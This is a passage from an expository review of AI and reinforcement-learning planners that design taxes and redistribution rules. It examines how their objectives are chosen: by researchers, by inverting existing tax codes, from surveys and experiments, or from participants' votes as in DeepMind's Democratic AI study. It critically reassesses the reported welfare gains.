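In the LLM Economist, how well the language-model planner did depended on the benchmark. Karten and colleagues report that, in the version of the economy with seven brackets and workers who can be dissatisfied with their taxes, the planner raised social welfare by 93% over the 2024 US federal rates. This was less than the 114% gain from a schedule they label "Saez".

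That schedule was the best one Karten and colleagues found in a grid search around the planner's final rates. They used it instead of the Saez formula because they couldn't estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets. Since the search started from the planner's rates and kept only improvements, its result was very unlikely to do worse than those rates.

In a simpler version, with three brackets and no dissatisfaction, they did use the Saez formula, estimating elasticities by varying the rates around the planner's solution. The resulting schedule again scored higher than the planner's. The planner had set lower rates in every bracket, which kept people working but redistributed less. They report that the planner came within 10% to 35% of the Saez optimum across the two cases.

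Yet Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner's taxes improve welfare "relative to Saez solutions", which neither comparison shows. They also describe a Saez schedule calculated once at the start from a regression. This would be a fairer baseline because it doesn't depend on the planner's taxes, and the planner may well have beaten it. But the results they present are for the schedules derived from the planner, which did better than the planner's own taxes. In their introduction they claim only that the planner reaches similar welfare, which is closer to the evidence.

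Much of the 93% gain over US rates may come from workers approving of the new rates, as judged by a language model from their biographies. The penalty for dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility, so a schedule that satisfied every worker penalized this much would raise their utility by about 100%, even if nobody's income or hours changed. For the one worker described in detail, the planner's final policy removed almost the entire penalty. A comparison with US rates for workers without the penalty would show how much of the gain comes from approval, but the three-bracket results don't include the US schedule.

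### Competing governments

Guo and colleagues report lower inequality and higher output in a simulated economy with two competing governments. Compared with independent PPO, a standard method in which each government and household learns on its own, their training method lowered the income Gini index by 5.0% and the wealth Gini index by 4.9%, and raised output by 4.1%. Both methods were tested in the same simulated economy, and neither was compared with an existing tax system, so the percentages measure how well one algorithm trains compared with another.

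They are also relative changes. The income Gini index fell from 27.7% to 26.3%, or 1.4 percentage points. The wealth index fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance given the spread across the 20 evaluation runs. Household consumption fell by 4.8%. The output gain also depends on the method used for comparison, and was 0.4% instead of 4.1% against the best of the other two methods.

With five governments, the new method produced the least output of the four methods, 7.6% less than the highest. But it also had the lowest inequality, and it probably did best on the governments' own objective. Compared with the method that produced the most output, its logarithm of output was only 0.5% lower, while one minus its income Gini index was 12% higher. A government with that objective should readily accept the lower output, but that doesn't mean its population would. The headline figures, which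 are for two governments, don't show this trade-off.

The governments' capital-tax settings generally rose as the number of groups grew from two to the intermediate sizes, and fell only at the largest size, with 50 groups. This is somewhat surprising, because capital flows towards low taxes in this economy, so one might expect more competitors to push capital taxes down. Guo and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

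### One economy, two objectives

*Economic World Model* provides the clearest evidence that the objective drives the tax, because Mi and colleagues changed the objective but kept the simulated economy the same. Their planner is a language model that proposes several tax policies, runs each through the simulated US economy, and picks one based on the results. The baseline is the same language model choosing a policy without the simulation. Each comparison uses five pairs of runs.

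When the goal was output, the planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than the baseline. Households kept more of their pay and worked more. By 2025, total hours were 13.3% higher and output 8.9% higher. A second set of runs added an invented epidemic shock in 2020 that cut hours and productivity for a year. In those runs the output gain was 10.3%, which is the figure given in the abstract.

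When the goal was social welfare, the planner chose higher and more progressive taxes than the baseline. By the final year, welfare was 34.4% higher, hours were 12.4% lower and output was 11.1% lower. The simulation therefore appears to favour tax cuts or tax increases depending on whether the planner's goal is output or welfare.

Pensions followed the same pattern. To raise output, the planner chose later retirement and generally lower contributions. To build up the pension fund, it raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%. The fund's balance rose by 87%, while output fell by 2.5%.

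The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The households copy patterns in survey data, and the network behind them explains only about 11% of the variation in how people's hours change, which makes it weak evidence for a 13% rise in hours. The welfare gain is also hard to interpret because households that imitate people may not work the hours that maximise the planner's utility function. A tax that makes them work less can then raise measured welfare by moving their hours closer to the level that maximises this function. The gain might reflect real overwork, or the function might not match what people want.

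The baseline is also modest. It is a language model that guesses without a simulation, so beating it shows that the simulation helps the model meet its goal inside that same simulation. The result doesn't show a gain over American tax policy.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

In all four systems, the researchers measured the gains in the same kind of simulated economy that the planner had trained or searched in, and mostly by the same score that the planner was maximising. Even the US tax schedule used as a baseline works differently in simulation, because the AI Economist and the LLM Economist return all the revenue in equal shares, while actual income taxes pay for roads and armies.

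A tax schedule taken from the real world can perform very badly in a simulated economy. Rawat describes a planner in the TaxAI economy that achieved four times the output per person of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US income tax. The second figure probably reflects how poorly the US schedule fits that simulated economy. If it carried over to the real world, the US income tax would eliminate about 95% of what the country could produce. Rawat calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function.

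Even with a perfect baseline, a 12% gain on one objective and a 93% gain on another would have no common unit. The two-person economy makes this easy to see. Introduce a flat tax of 37.5% where there was none, and score the same change in several ways:

| Objective | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Total output | −37.5% |
| Sum of utilities | −14% |
| Geometric mean of utilities | +33% |
| Poorer person's consumption | +56% |
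| Nash product of utilities | +78% |
| Poorer person's utility | +173% |

The geometric mean and the Nash product express the same value judgement, but the percentage gain is more than twice as large under the Nash product, because the Nash product of two people's utilities is the square of their geometric mean. Percentage gains in utility also depend on where the designer sets zero. A rise in weighted utility from 5.0 to 5.4 is an 8% gain, but if the designer adds 5 to everyone's utility, the same rise is from 10.0 to 10.4, a 4% gain.

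Hours worked, output and each group's income after tax mean the same thing whatever objective the planner maximises. If a study reports them, readers who reject its objective can still judge the policy for themselves.

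## Learning the objective from past decisions and surveys

In all the studies so far, researchers chose the planner's objective themselves. They could instead try to infer one from governments' past policies or from survey answers about how to weigh one person's gain against another's. This should appeal to anyone uneasy about a programmer picking the value of p, but it replaces the programmer's judgement with assumptions about why governments and survey respondents chose as they did.

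### Running the tax formula backwards

The Saez formula turns welfare weights into a tax rate. If the existing rate is already the best one by the government's own standards, the formula can also turn the rate back into weights. Start from

T' = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

and divide each side by one minus itself, which gives T'/(1 − T') = (1 − G)/(a·e). Then solve for G:

G = 1 − a·e·T' / (1 − T')

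Economists call this inverse optimal taxation. With Diamond and Saez's figures for the top one per cent of American earners and the actual top rate of 42.5%, G is 1 − 0.375 × 0.74, or about 0.72, the weight mentioned earlier. A government that chose this rate deliberately, and accepted Diamond and Saez's elasticity of 0.25, values an extra dollar for these earners at 72 cents of public revenue.

With an elasticity of 0.57, the same tax rate implies a weight of 0.37, and with an elasticity of 1, it implies −0.11. A negative weight means the government would count a loss to the rich as a gain even if nobody received the money. The formula gives a negative weight whenever the tax rate is above the revenue-maximizing rate, 1/(1 + a·e). Above that rate, a tax cut would benefit both taxpayers and the treasury, so a negative weight might reflect a mistake about the elasticity rather than hostility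 to the rich.

Because G is an average, finding the weight on one income group requires comparing two averages. If the average weight is 0.60 for the top 10% of earners and 0.59 for the top 9%, the people in between have a weight of 0.69. If the second average were 0.58, their weight would be 0.78, so an error of 0.01 in that average becomes an error of 0.09 in the weight. Estimates for narrow income groups are therefore much less reliable than those for everyone above some threshold.

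### What existing taxes imply

*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2008) applied this method to France. Its main sample consisted of single workers in a 1995 household survey, whose marginal rates rose from 18% at the bottom to 36% at the top. These rates implied positive weights that fell as income rose, as most people would expect.

Then they counted health insurance contributions as a tax, because contributions rise with pay while everyone gets roughly the same cover. This added about 15 percentage points to the marginal rates. The weights on the top 5% of earners became negative with an elasticity of 0.5, but were all positive with an elasticity of 0.1. They turned negative at an elasticity of about 0.35, or 0.75 without the health contributions. Published estimates for French workers fall on both sides of 0.35. Adding value-added tax would have made negative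 weights even more likely.

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Hendren (2020) found no negative weights for the United States. Using all 2012 income tax returns and an elasticity of 0.3 for most taxpayers, he calculated what it costs the government to give people at each income one more dollar through the tax system. At the top, a dollar of tax relief costs about $0.65, because lower rates lead people to earn more and pay some of the money back in tax. At the bottom, it costs about $1.15, because some people change how much they earn to collect a larger tax credit.

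If the tax schedule is the best one available, these costs are also the welfare weights. A dollar of public money must then produce the same amount of welfare wherever the government spends it, so people who cost more to help must have higher weights. The implied weights fall from 1.15 to 0.65, and they stayed positive when Hendren tried elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5.

Hendren also uses these weights as prices for redistribution, a use that doesn't require assuming the government chose well. Giving a poor person one dollar through the tax system costs the rich about $1.77 (1.15 divided by 0.65). A project that helps the poor by a dollar is therefore better value than a tax change if it costs the rich $1.50, and worse if it costs them $2.

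Dutch parties submit detailed tax proposals to a government agency that calculates the economic effects of their election programmes, which provides unusually good data on political intentions. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) inferred the welfare weights implied by four parties' proposals for the 2002 election. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. However, every party gave its highest weights to people with middle incomes, and gave less weight to the working poor. The weights on top incomes were slightly negative.

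The negative weights disappeared when Jacobs and colleagues halved the elasticities, but the preference for the middle remained in every test. The parties' weights also differed little from those implied by the existing tax system. The Socialist Party's weights differed from the existing ones by 14%, and those of the other three parties by 5% or less, on a measure based on the variance of the weights.

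The method infers social preferences even from details of a tax code that may be arbitrary. For example, the Socialist Party wanted to withdraw a child subsidy entirely at an income of 90,000 euros, so in the results it appears to care much more about families just below that line than about families just above it. The cutoff was probably chosen because it is a round number.

*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* compared 17 EU countries and the United States and found mostly non-negative weights. The working poor were again the exception, in countries whose benefits go mainly to people without work.

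### Learning a power mean from choices

Inverse optimal taxation needs a tax schedule and a theory of how people respond to it. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study a more general problem, in which a decision maker has faced many choices of any kind and we know how well off each option would have left each person. They assume that the decision maker ranks options by a power mean of people's welfare, possibly giving some people more weight than others, and ask how much data is needed to recover that mean.

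Suppose an official chooses utilities of (4, 4) for two people over (2, 9). A utilitarian would have picked (2, 9), which has the higher average. So would someone maximising the geometric mean (p = 0), which is 4.24 for (2, 9) and 4 for (4, 4). The power mean of 2 and 9 falls to 4 when p is about −0.21, so the official's choice implies that p is below about −0.21. If the official also prefers (2, 9) to (3, 3), p must be above about −1.44. Each further choice can narrow the range.

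This assumes that the two people count equally. If they don't, a weighted average could also explain the first choice, as long as the first person has more than 5/7 of the weight. To test this, we could offer the official a choice between (4, 4) and (9, 2). If the official chose (4, 4) again, no weighted average could explain both choices.

The power mean depends on where zero utility is set, so the inferred p does too. If every utility is raised by 10, the choice is between (14, 14) and (12, 19), and preferring the equal option now implies a p below about −3.1. A value of p learned on one utility scale therefore can't be carried over to a simulation whose scale has a different zero.

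Pardeshi and colleagues prove results for two kinds of data. In the first, the decision maker gives each option a numerical score. If each person's weight is known, the amount of data needed to predict new scores to a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of people, d, but it does grow with the range of possible utilities. If the weights must also be learned, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to d·log d.

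In the second kind, we see only which of two options the decision maker preferred. Let n be the number of comparisons. With known weights, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule's error rate on new comparisons exceeds that of the best possible power mean by no more than

16·√[ (2(log₂ d + 1)·log(n + 1) + log(8/δ)) / n ]

If the weights are unknown, 2(log₂ d + 1) becomes 8(d·log₂ d + 1). The logarithm helps with large populations, since log₂ d rises only from about 4 to 27 as the population grows from 18 people to 100 million.

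The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With 18 people, known weights and 95% confidence, 10,000 comparisons give an upper limit of 1.6 on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A million comparisons lower the limit to about 0.19. With unknown weights, even a million comparisons don't bring it below 1. Learning usually goes better than these worst-case limits, but the theorem mainly shows how the need for data grows.

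It also limits errors in prediction but may not find the right p. Every p below −0.21 correctly predicts the choice of (4, 4) over (2, 9), yet some of those values would lead to quite different taxes. If the official doesn't use a power mean, the method finds the power mean that fits best, which may still fit badly.

Real decision makers are inconsistent, so Pardeshi and colleagues also allow for noise. In the simpler version, each recorded choice is wrong with a fixed probability ρ, which multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)². That is a factor of 1.6 if one choice in ten is wrong and 25 if four in ten are. In the other version, mistakes are more common when the options are close. The probability of preferring option u to option v is

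1 / (1 + exp(−τ·(log M(u) − log M(v))))

where M is the power mean and τ measures how reliably the decision maker picks the better option. With p = −1, the power means of (4, 4) and (2, 9) are 4 and 3.27. The official then picks (4, 4) 55% of the time if τ = 1 and 88% of the time if τ = 10.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm using data from an American nonprofit that delivers donated food. An earlier project had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations valued each possible delivery. The researchers chose a value of p and a set of weights, generated scores or choices from them, and added noise. They then checked whether the algorithm, which tries many values of p and adjusts the weights for each one, could recover the original p and weights.

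With scored options and a true p of 2.72, the estimates moved towards the true value as the data grew and the noise shrank. With pairwise choices and a true p of −1.62, the estimates varied more, possibly because the predictions hardly change with p when p is negative. The second test matters more for taxes, because favouring the worst off requires a low or negative p, while any p above 1 favours the better off.

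The experiments show that the algorithm can find a power mean when decisions follow one. They didn't use the nonprofit's actual delivery choices, so they don't show that anyone's real decisions follow a power mean.

### Asking people to trade gains

With surveys, researchers can ask people about the trade-off directly instead of guessing at a decision maker's reasons. The most recent large estimate comes from Layard and Oparina's *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,068 British adults in August 2025. Respondents were told that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 10, was worth 100 units. They then set a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much each later step was worth.

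The median answer was 80 for the step from 4 to 5, 69 for 6 to 7, and 49 for 9 to 10. So the typical respondent thought helping the least satisfied was about twice as valuable as helping the most satisfied. Layard and Oparina summarise the answers as a welfare function that adds up utilities raised to the power 1 − α, with α = 0.48. This is a power mean with p of about 0.5, so it is roughly equivalent to adding up the square roots of utilities.

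Someone with these views would choose (2, 9) over (4, 4), because the square roots add up to 4.41 for the first and 4 for the second. In the two-person economy used earlier, p = 0.5 gives a best tax of about 19%, between 0% for the utilitarian objective and 26.9% for the Nash product.

The estimate of 0.48 is less reliable than its small margin of error suggests. A fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and α was −0.10 in that group, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 among those who found the questions clear. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low. This is plausible, since people who move a dial at random will give every step about the same value, which pushes α towards zero.

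The form of the question seems to matter even more. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 British adults about gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth over 50 in Layard and Oparina's results and between 2 and 13 in Cooper's. The lower figures imply a p between roughly −0.8 and −2.3, which reverses the choice between (4, 4) and (2, 9). In questions about income, α also varies with the form of the question. It usually falls between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, but ranges from 1 to over 3 when they compare whole societies.

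In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) ran two online experiments in the US with real money and about 4,000 participants in total. Participants saw pairs of real recipients with different after-tax incomes and decided whether to take money from one and give it to the other. A participant who is only just willing to take $600 from the richer person to give the poorer one $400 values a dollar to the richer person two-thirds (400/600) as much as a dollar to the poorer one.

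On average, doubling a recipient's income cut their weight to somewhere between 0.66 and 0.81. Economists describe this with an elasticity, here between −0.3 and −0.6. Capozza and Srinivasan compare it with the weights implied by American policy and with the inverse-consumption weights common in tax research. Their comparisons translate as follows:

| Source of the weights | Elasticity with respect to income | Weight on someone with twice the income |
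|---|---|---|
| US tax schedule, from Hendren | about −0.1 | 0.93 |
| US transfer policies | about −0.27 | 0.83 |
| Participants in the experiments | −0.3 to −0.6 | 0.81 to 0.66 |
| Inverse of consumption | −1 | 0.50 |

This evidence suggests that Americans want more redistribution than they have, but less than many economists assume. An optimal tax calculation using the participants' weights gave marginal rates 13 to 25 percentage points above current ones. The AI Economist's inverse-income weights are of the same type as those in the last row, so its planner probably favours the poor more strongly than these participants would.

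The American and British figures are hard to reconcile. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds half as much satisfaction for someone with twice the income. A plain sum of utilities would therefore give that person's extra dollar a weight of 0.5, and the British respondents' preference for favouring the dissatisfied would lower it further. The Americans gave a weight of 0.66 or more. They may have considered merit as well as need, or people may answer differently when the question is about dollars.

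Capozza and Srinivasan (2025), in a pre-registration also titled *Who Should Get Money?*, plan to give 2,000 people a revised version twice, four weeks apart. If individuals' answers change a lot between the two rounds, it would be hard to treat them as settled values.

Another survey casts doubt on the power mean itself. For any p below 1, moving a little money from a richer person to a poorer one raises the power mean of incomes. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) reports an experiment on a representative French sample in which up to 60% of respondents rejected such transfers as a way to reduce inequality. They were more favourable to transfers that showed solidarity among people with lower incomes. An extended Gini index, whose weights depend on rank, matched their answers better than a utilitarian function did. This gives some support to rank-based objectives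 such as equality times productivity, but not to the particular weights that objective uses.

### Separating values from beliefs

A decision depends on both what the decision maker expects to happen and what they value, and a tax rate alone isn't enough to separate the two. Suppose the government of the two-person economy sets a tax of 37.5%. If it believes the elasticity is 1, this rate maximises the poorer person's consumption, so the government seems to give no weight to the richer person's consumption. If it believes the elasticity is 0.25, the same rate maximises a weighted sum in which the poorer person has 70% of the weight and the richer person 30%. With that belief, a government that cared only about the poorer person's consumption would have chosen 75%.

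Bourguignon and Spadaro prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any tax system is consistent with positive weights on everyone if the government believes the elasticity is low enough. They conclude that the French authorities either thought high earners would barely respond to taxes or gave some of them a negative weight, but we can't tell which from the tax rates.

Learning from choices has the same weakness. When the official picked (4, 4) over (2, 9), we inferred a p below −0.21. But if the official expected the second option to produce (2, 6), its average was 4, and any p below 1 would explain the choice. Pardeshi and colleagues motivate their work with pandemic decisions such as closing schools, and people's beliefs about the consequences of those decisions differed widely. An official who closed schools might have cared a great deal about the medically vulnerable or overestimated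 how much children spread the virus.

Political pressure is a third influence on the weights, which is why Jacobs and colleagues call them "political weights." They think politics explains most of what they found. Middle-income voters are numerous, so every party courts them. Parties also have to form coalitions after an election, which discourages radical proposals. On this reading, a high weight on the middle class reflects its number of votes more than anyone's idea of fairness.

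The problem of beliefs can be partly addressed. In the Netherlands, the agency that assesses election programmes publishes the elasticities it uses, and the parties seem to disagree little about them. Jacobs and colleagues could therefore invert each party's proposal using elasticities close to those the party had in mind. The Dutch case is close to the best available for the inverse method, but it doesn't address the problem of political pressure, and few other countries have such an agency.

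Experiments can control what participants believe. The participants in Capozza and Srinivasan's study knew exactly how much each person would gain or lose, and the instructions never mentioned the government. Their answers therefore shouldn't depend on what they think about tax avoidance or bureaucracy. But a one-off transfer between two strangers may not bring out the same values as a permanent tax on millions of people.

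Rodemeier and Sun (2025), in *Normative Redistribution Preferences*, measure values and beliefs separately in the same people. In a registered study that had grown to five waves by August 2026, they ask American adults to choose between transfers to families with different incomes and to say how strongly they think people respond to taxes. In the second wave, the researchers told some of the 2,456 participants what studies have found about those responses, to see whether this would change their choices.

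In the third wave, many people preferred an option that gave less to a poor family over one that gave the family more but also sent more money to the US Treasury. Rodemeier and Sun call this "government aversion". Voters who feel this way will oppose a redistributive tax even if they care a lot about the poor, and an inverse tax calculation would wrongly classify them as indifferent to the poor.

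The planned fifth wave is meant to measure the aversion in dollars. In one part, participants will choose between giving a family $1,000 tax-free and giving it $2,000 taxed at some rate. At 45%, the second option leaves the family with $1,100 and sends $900 to the government. Anyone who prefers the first option is giving up $100 of the family's money to keep $900 away from the Treasury. In the simulations described earlier, this motive usually can't arise, because the planner hands all the revenue back and nobody doubts that it will.

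### Learning how people respond by changing the tax

A government that is unsure how people will respond to a tax could also vary the tax and watch what they do. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Roberto Colomboni and Maximilian Kasy analyse this in *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (2025). They keep the value judgement fixed and ask how quickly a policymaker can learn the best tax when nobody can observe welfare directly.

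In their basic model, people arrive one at a time and the policymaker sets a tax x between 0 and 1 for each. The person goes ahead with a taxed activity if it is worth at least x to them. The policymaker sees whether they went ahead, and so how much revenue came in, but not how much the activity was worth. Social welfare is revenue plus λ times the person's gain after tax, where λ is the welfare weight. If D(x) is the share of people who go ahead at tax x, average welfare is

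x·D(x) + λ·(the area under D between x and 1)

The area appears because someone who would have gone ahead at a higher tax must be gaining at least the difference between that tax and the current one. How people respond to higher taxes therefore shows how much they gain at the current one, even though nobody reports their utility.

Suppose that D(x) = 1 − x and λ is 0.5, so the best tax is one third. To work out how good that tax is, the policymaker needs to know how many people would go ahead at higher rates, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, and has to charge some people those rates to find out. By contrast, a shop that only wants to maximise revenue can judge a price by charging it.

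This makes welfare harder to maximise than revenue. Over T rounds, the total welfare lost compared with always using the best tax grows in proportion to T^(2/3) under the best possible method, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among a few options with visible rewards, the loss grows as T^(1/2). Halving the average loss per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in the standard problem. The T^(1/2) rate is achievable for welfare if people's behaviour follows a stable pattern and welfare has a single smooth peak.

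The method deals with the Lucas critique better than old data can, because it measures responses to the taxes under consideration. A real government could hardly charge people randomly chosen tax rates of 90%, but a planner inside a simulation can. Neither kind of experiment provides any information about λ, which the policymaker has to supply at the start.

### From describing values to adopting them

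Even a perfect estimate of what a government valued wouldn't show that the government was right to value it. Using such an estimate as a planner's objective is also circular. The weight of 0.72 came from the American top rate of 42.5%, so putting it back into the Saez formula with the same elasticity returns 42.5%. A planner trained on those weights should recommend the existing tax, and if it doesn't, the cause is a difference between the simulated economy and the formula that produced the weights.

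Survey weights avoid this circularity because they come from outside the tax system, but using them requires deciding whose answers should count. In the American experiments, Republicans and people with above-median incomes gave less progressive weights. In the British survey, young people and people with higher incomes cared more about inequality. The data also don't determine whether to use the median or the mean. Layard and Oparina use the median on the principle that the median voter's view should be decisive. Using the mean would raise their α from 0.48 to 0.62.

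Some economists would keep such weights out of the analysis. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* distinguishes between weights that correct for a dollar being worth less to the rich and weights that express special concern for the disadvantaged. It argues that analysts need the first kind to measure total welfare, but that the second kind involves moral judgements that belong to democratically accountable decision makers. A planner that must produce a single recommendation needs a number for both, so researchers can at most report results for several weights and let officials choose.

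The negative weights are the hardest case for taking the objective from data. A planner using Bourguignon and Spadaro's high-elasticity estimates for France would score higher by taking money from the top 5% of earners and destroying it. Most researchers would set those weights to zero before training, but they would then be choosing the objective themselves.

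## Learning the objective from votes

Researchers can also avoid writing down a welfare function by letting people vote and scoring the planner by the number of votes its policy wins. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, built the best-known system of this kind at the AI company DeepMind and tested it on thousands of paid participants. Unlike inferring an objective from a government's past decisions, their method needs no theory of why the government made them, because voters judge policies they have just lived under.

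### An investment game for four

Each game has four players and ten rounds. In every round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, an amount that stays fixed throughout the game. The players decide how many coins to put into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner decides how to share it out.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three simple rules. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

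| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under equal shares, a coin in the fund grows to 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. Players therefore earn more by keeping their coins, and in the first experiment contributions fell over the rounds. Proportional shares remove this incentive but leave the rich player far ahead.

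The third rule, which I'll call relative shares, favours people who have little but give a large share of it. But the rich player loses coins by contributing. Even if all four players put in everything, the rich player puts in 10 coins and gets 6.4 back. In the experiment, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### Imitation players and imitation voters

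Because training a planner on live players would have been too slow and expensive, Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitate people. Each network receives everyone's contributions and payouts, keeps a memory of earlier rounds, and predicts how many coins one player will contribute next.

These simulated players also vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of someone's vote was their payout from the fund divided by the coins they started with. The probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B is therefore

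1 / (1 + exp(−1.4·(R_A − R_B)))

where R is that ratio added up over the ten rounds. If R is higher by 1 under rule A, the player votes for A 80% of the time.

This formula favours the poor. To raise R by 1, the planner has to pay an extra 2 coins over the whole game to a player who gets 2 coins a round, but an extra 10 coins to the rich player. The planner can therefore shift all three poorer players' votes by the same amount for 6 coins, less than it takes to shift the rich player's vote. The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep, so a rule gains support if it gets someone to contribute 5 more coins and pays 5 more back, even though that person is no better off.

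The planner is a network that receives each player's endowment and contribution for the current round and outputs four shares. It has no memory, so it can't penalise a player for what they did in an earlier round. Koster and colleagues trained it with 10,000 policy-gradient updates, each using 2,048 simulated votes. In every vote, its opponent was the relative-shares rule, which had won a simulated tournament among blends of the three simple rules. A planner trained to maximise votes always needs an opponent, and training against a different one might have produced a different policy.

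### How people voted

New participants then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. They had to work out from experience how each rule behaved, then voted on which one to play again for money. The planner's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional shares and 54.5% against relative shares.

The last result is weaker than it looks. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues break the votes down by starting coins and give the simulated voters' predictions:

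| Coins per round | Real votes for the planner's rule over relative shares | Simulated votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The published article pools the two most unequal settings and reports a 47.4% vote share for the planner's rule, with no reliable difference between the rules. Across all four unequal settings, the planner's rule won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%. Most of its overall lead comes from the setting with no inequality, where everyone starts with 10 coins. Relative and proportional shares are the same rule in that setting, so its votes provide no evidence about how to treat people who start with less.

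The published percentage uses a total of 1,744 votes, but the five settings add up to 1,768, which fits the study's overall number of participants. With the larger total, the planner's share would be 53.8%.

The planner clearly beat equal and proportional shares. It did about as well as the best simple rule whenever some players started with less than others.

### The rule the planner found

The planner's rule resembles relative shares, except that a player who contributes less than about half of their coins gets almost nothing back. A rich player who puts in 2 of 10 coins therefore gets very little, while a poorer player who puts in 2 of 2 does well. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of dilemma like rules that penalise free riders. The rule also balanced total earnings and equality well, although the planner's score included neither.

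Participants voted mostly out of self-interest. After voting, they answered seven questions about the two rules, and by far the strongest predictor of their vote was which rule they thought would make them personally better off. They also rated the planner's rule as more transparent than equal shares, even though equal shares is the simpler rule. They may have rated highly whichever rule had paid them well.

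A social welfare function is supposed to express a view about what would be good for everyone. When the planner's objective is a total of mostly self-interested votes, it shows how many people gained but very little about how much anyone lost.

### Rational players and human referees

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on "rational" players, which didn't imitate people. After each round, each player changed its contribution in whichever direction would have increased its own earnings if the other players' contributions had stayed the same. The rational players voted by the same formula as the imitation players.

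With unequal endowments, this planner learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the rich one, which should win three votes out of four. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everybody, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitation players. The difference was not reliable when everyone started with 10 coins.

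This is good evidence for training a planner on realistic behaviour, but weaker evidence against reward-learning agents in general, because these rational players followed a very simple procedure and had only ten rounds to adjust. The agents in the AI Economist learn from far more experience.

The last experiment tested the planner against human referees. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players for the role, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The planner's rule got 62.4% of the votes in games where the players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The referees were more reluctant than the planner to give the rich player a low payout, and they didn't reward the poorer players enough for contributing most of what they had.

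However, the referees had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, whereas the planner had trained on about five million games. The referees also had to decide each round's payouts on the spot. A person with more time and a spreadsheet might have designed something better.

### Planners that maximise earnings instead

Later work has also used learned planners, but not always with an objective learned from votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise players' total earnings. In their game, the planner hands out resources from a common pool, which lasts only if players give enough back. The planner learned to share more equally when the pool was full and to exclude players who gave nothing back, though these exclusions usually lasted only a few rounds.

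The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that behaves similarly. It is a mixture of equal shares and shares proportional to what each player last gave back. The weight on equal shares is

w = (R/200)^22

where R is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. Equal shares have a weight of 32% when the pool is at 190, but only 10% at 180.

A retrained planner produced higher total earnings than this rule, but also more inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. Maximising earnings would therefore favour a different policy here than maximising popularity. The instructions might explain part of the preference, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told the planner's groups only what the planner was designed to achieve.

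In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the planner again has no voters. It redistributes resources within a network of local pools to encourage cooperation and keep the resources sustainable, while the simulated players' strategies evolve according to their payoffs.

### Voting on objectives

People could also vote on the planner's objective and leave the policy to the planner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a framework for this that they call Social Environment Design. It repeats the same loop:

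1. The participants report their preferences over a list of welfare functions, such as the sum of utilities, the Nash product and the utility of the worst off.
2. A voting rule turns these reports into one objective. The planner's own preferences can count too.
3. The planner chooses the policy that scores highest on that objective, without moving more than a distance δ from the existing policy.
4. The participants live under the policy for a while. The next round starts from wherever the economy has ended up.

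With a limit of 5 percentage points per round, for example, a planner would need four rounds to raise a tax from zero to 20%. Voters could change course before the tax had risen very far. The limit would also slow good reforms.

Voting on objectives can lead to a different tax from voting on policies. To see how, add a third person to the two-person economy, so that the three can earn 1, 2 and 3 coins per unit of labour. The government again sets a flat tax and shares the revenue equally. The table gives each person's utility under four taxes:

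| Tax rate | Why this rate | Poorest | Middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Maximises the sum of utilities | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 12.5% | The middle person's favourite | 0.89 | 2.04 | 3.96 |
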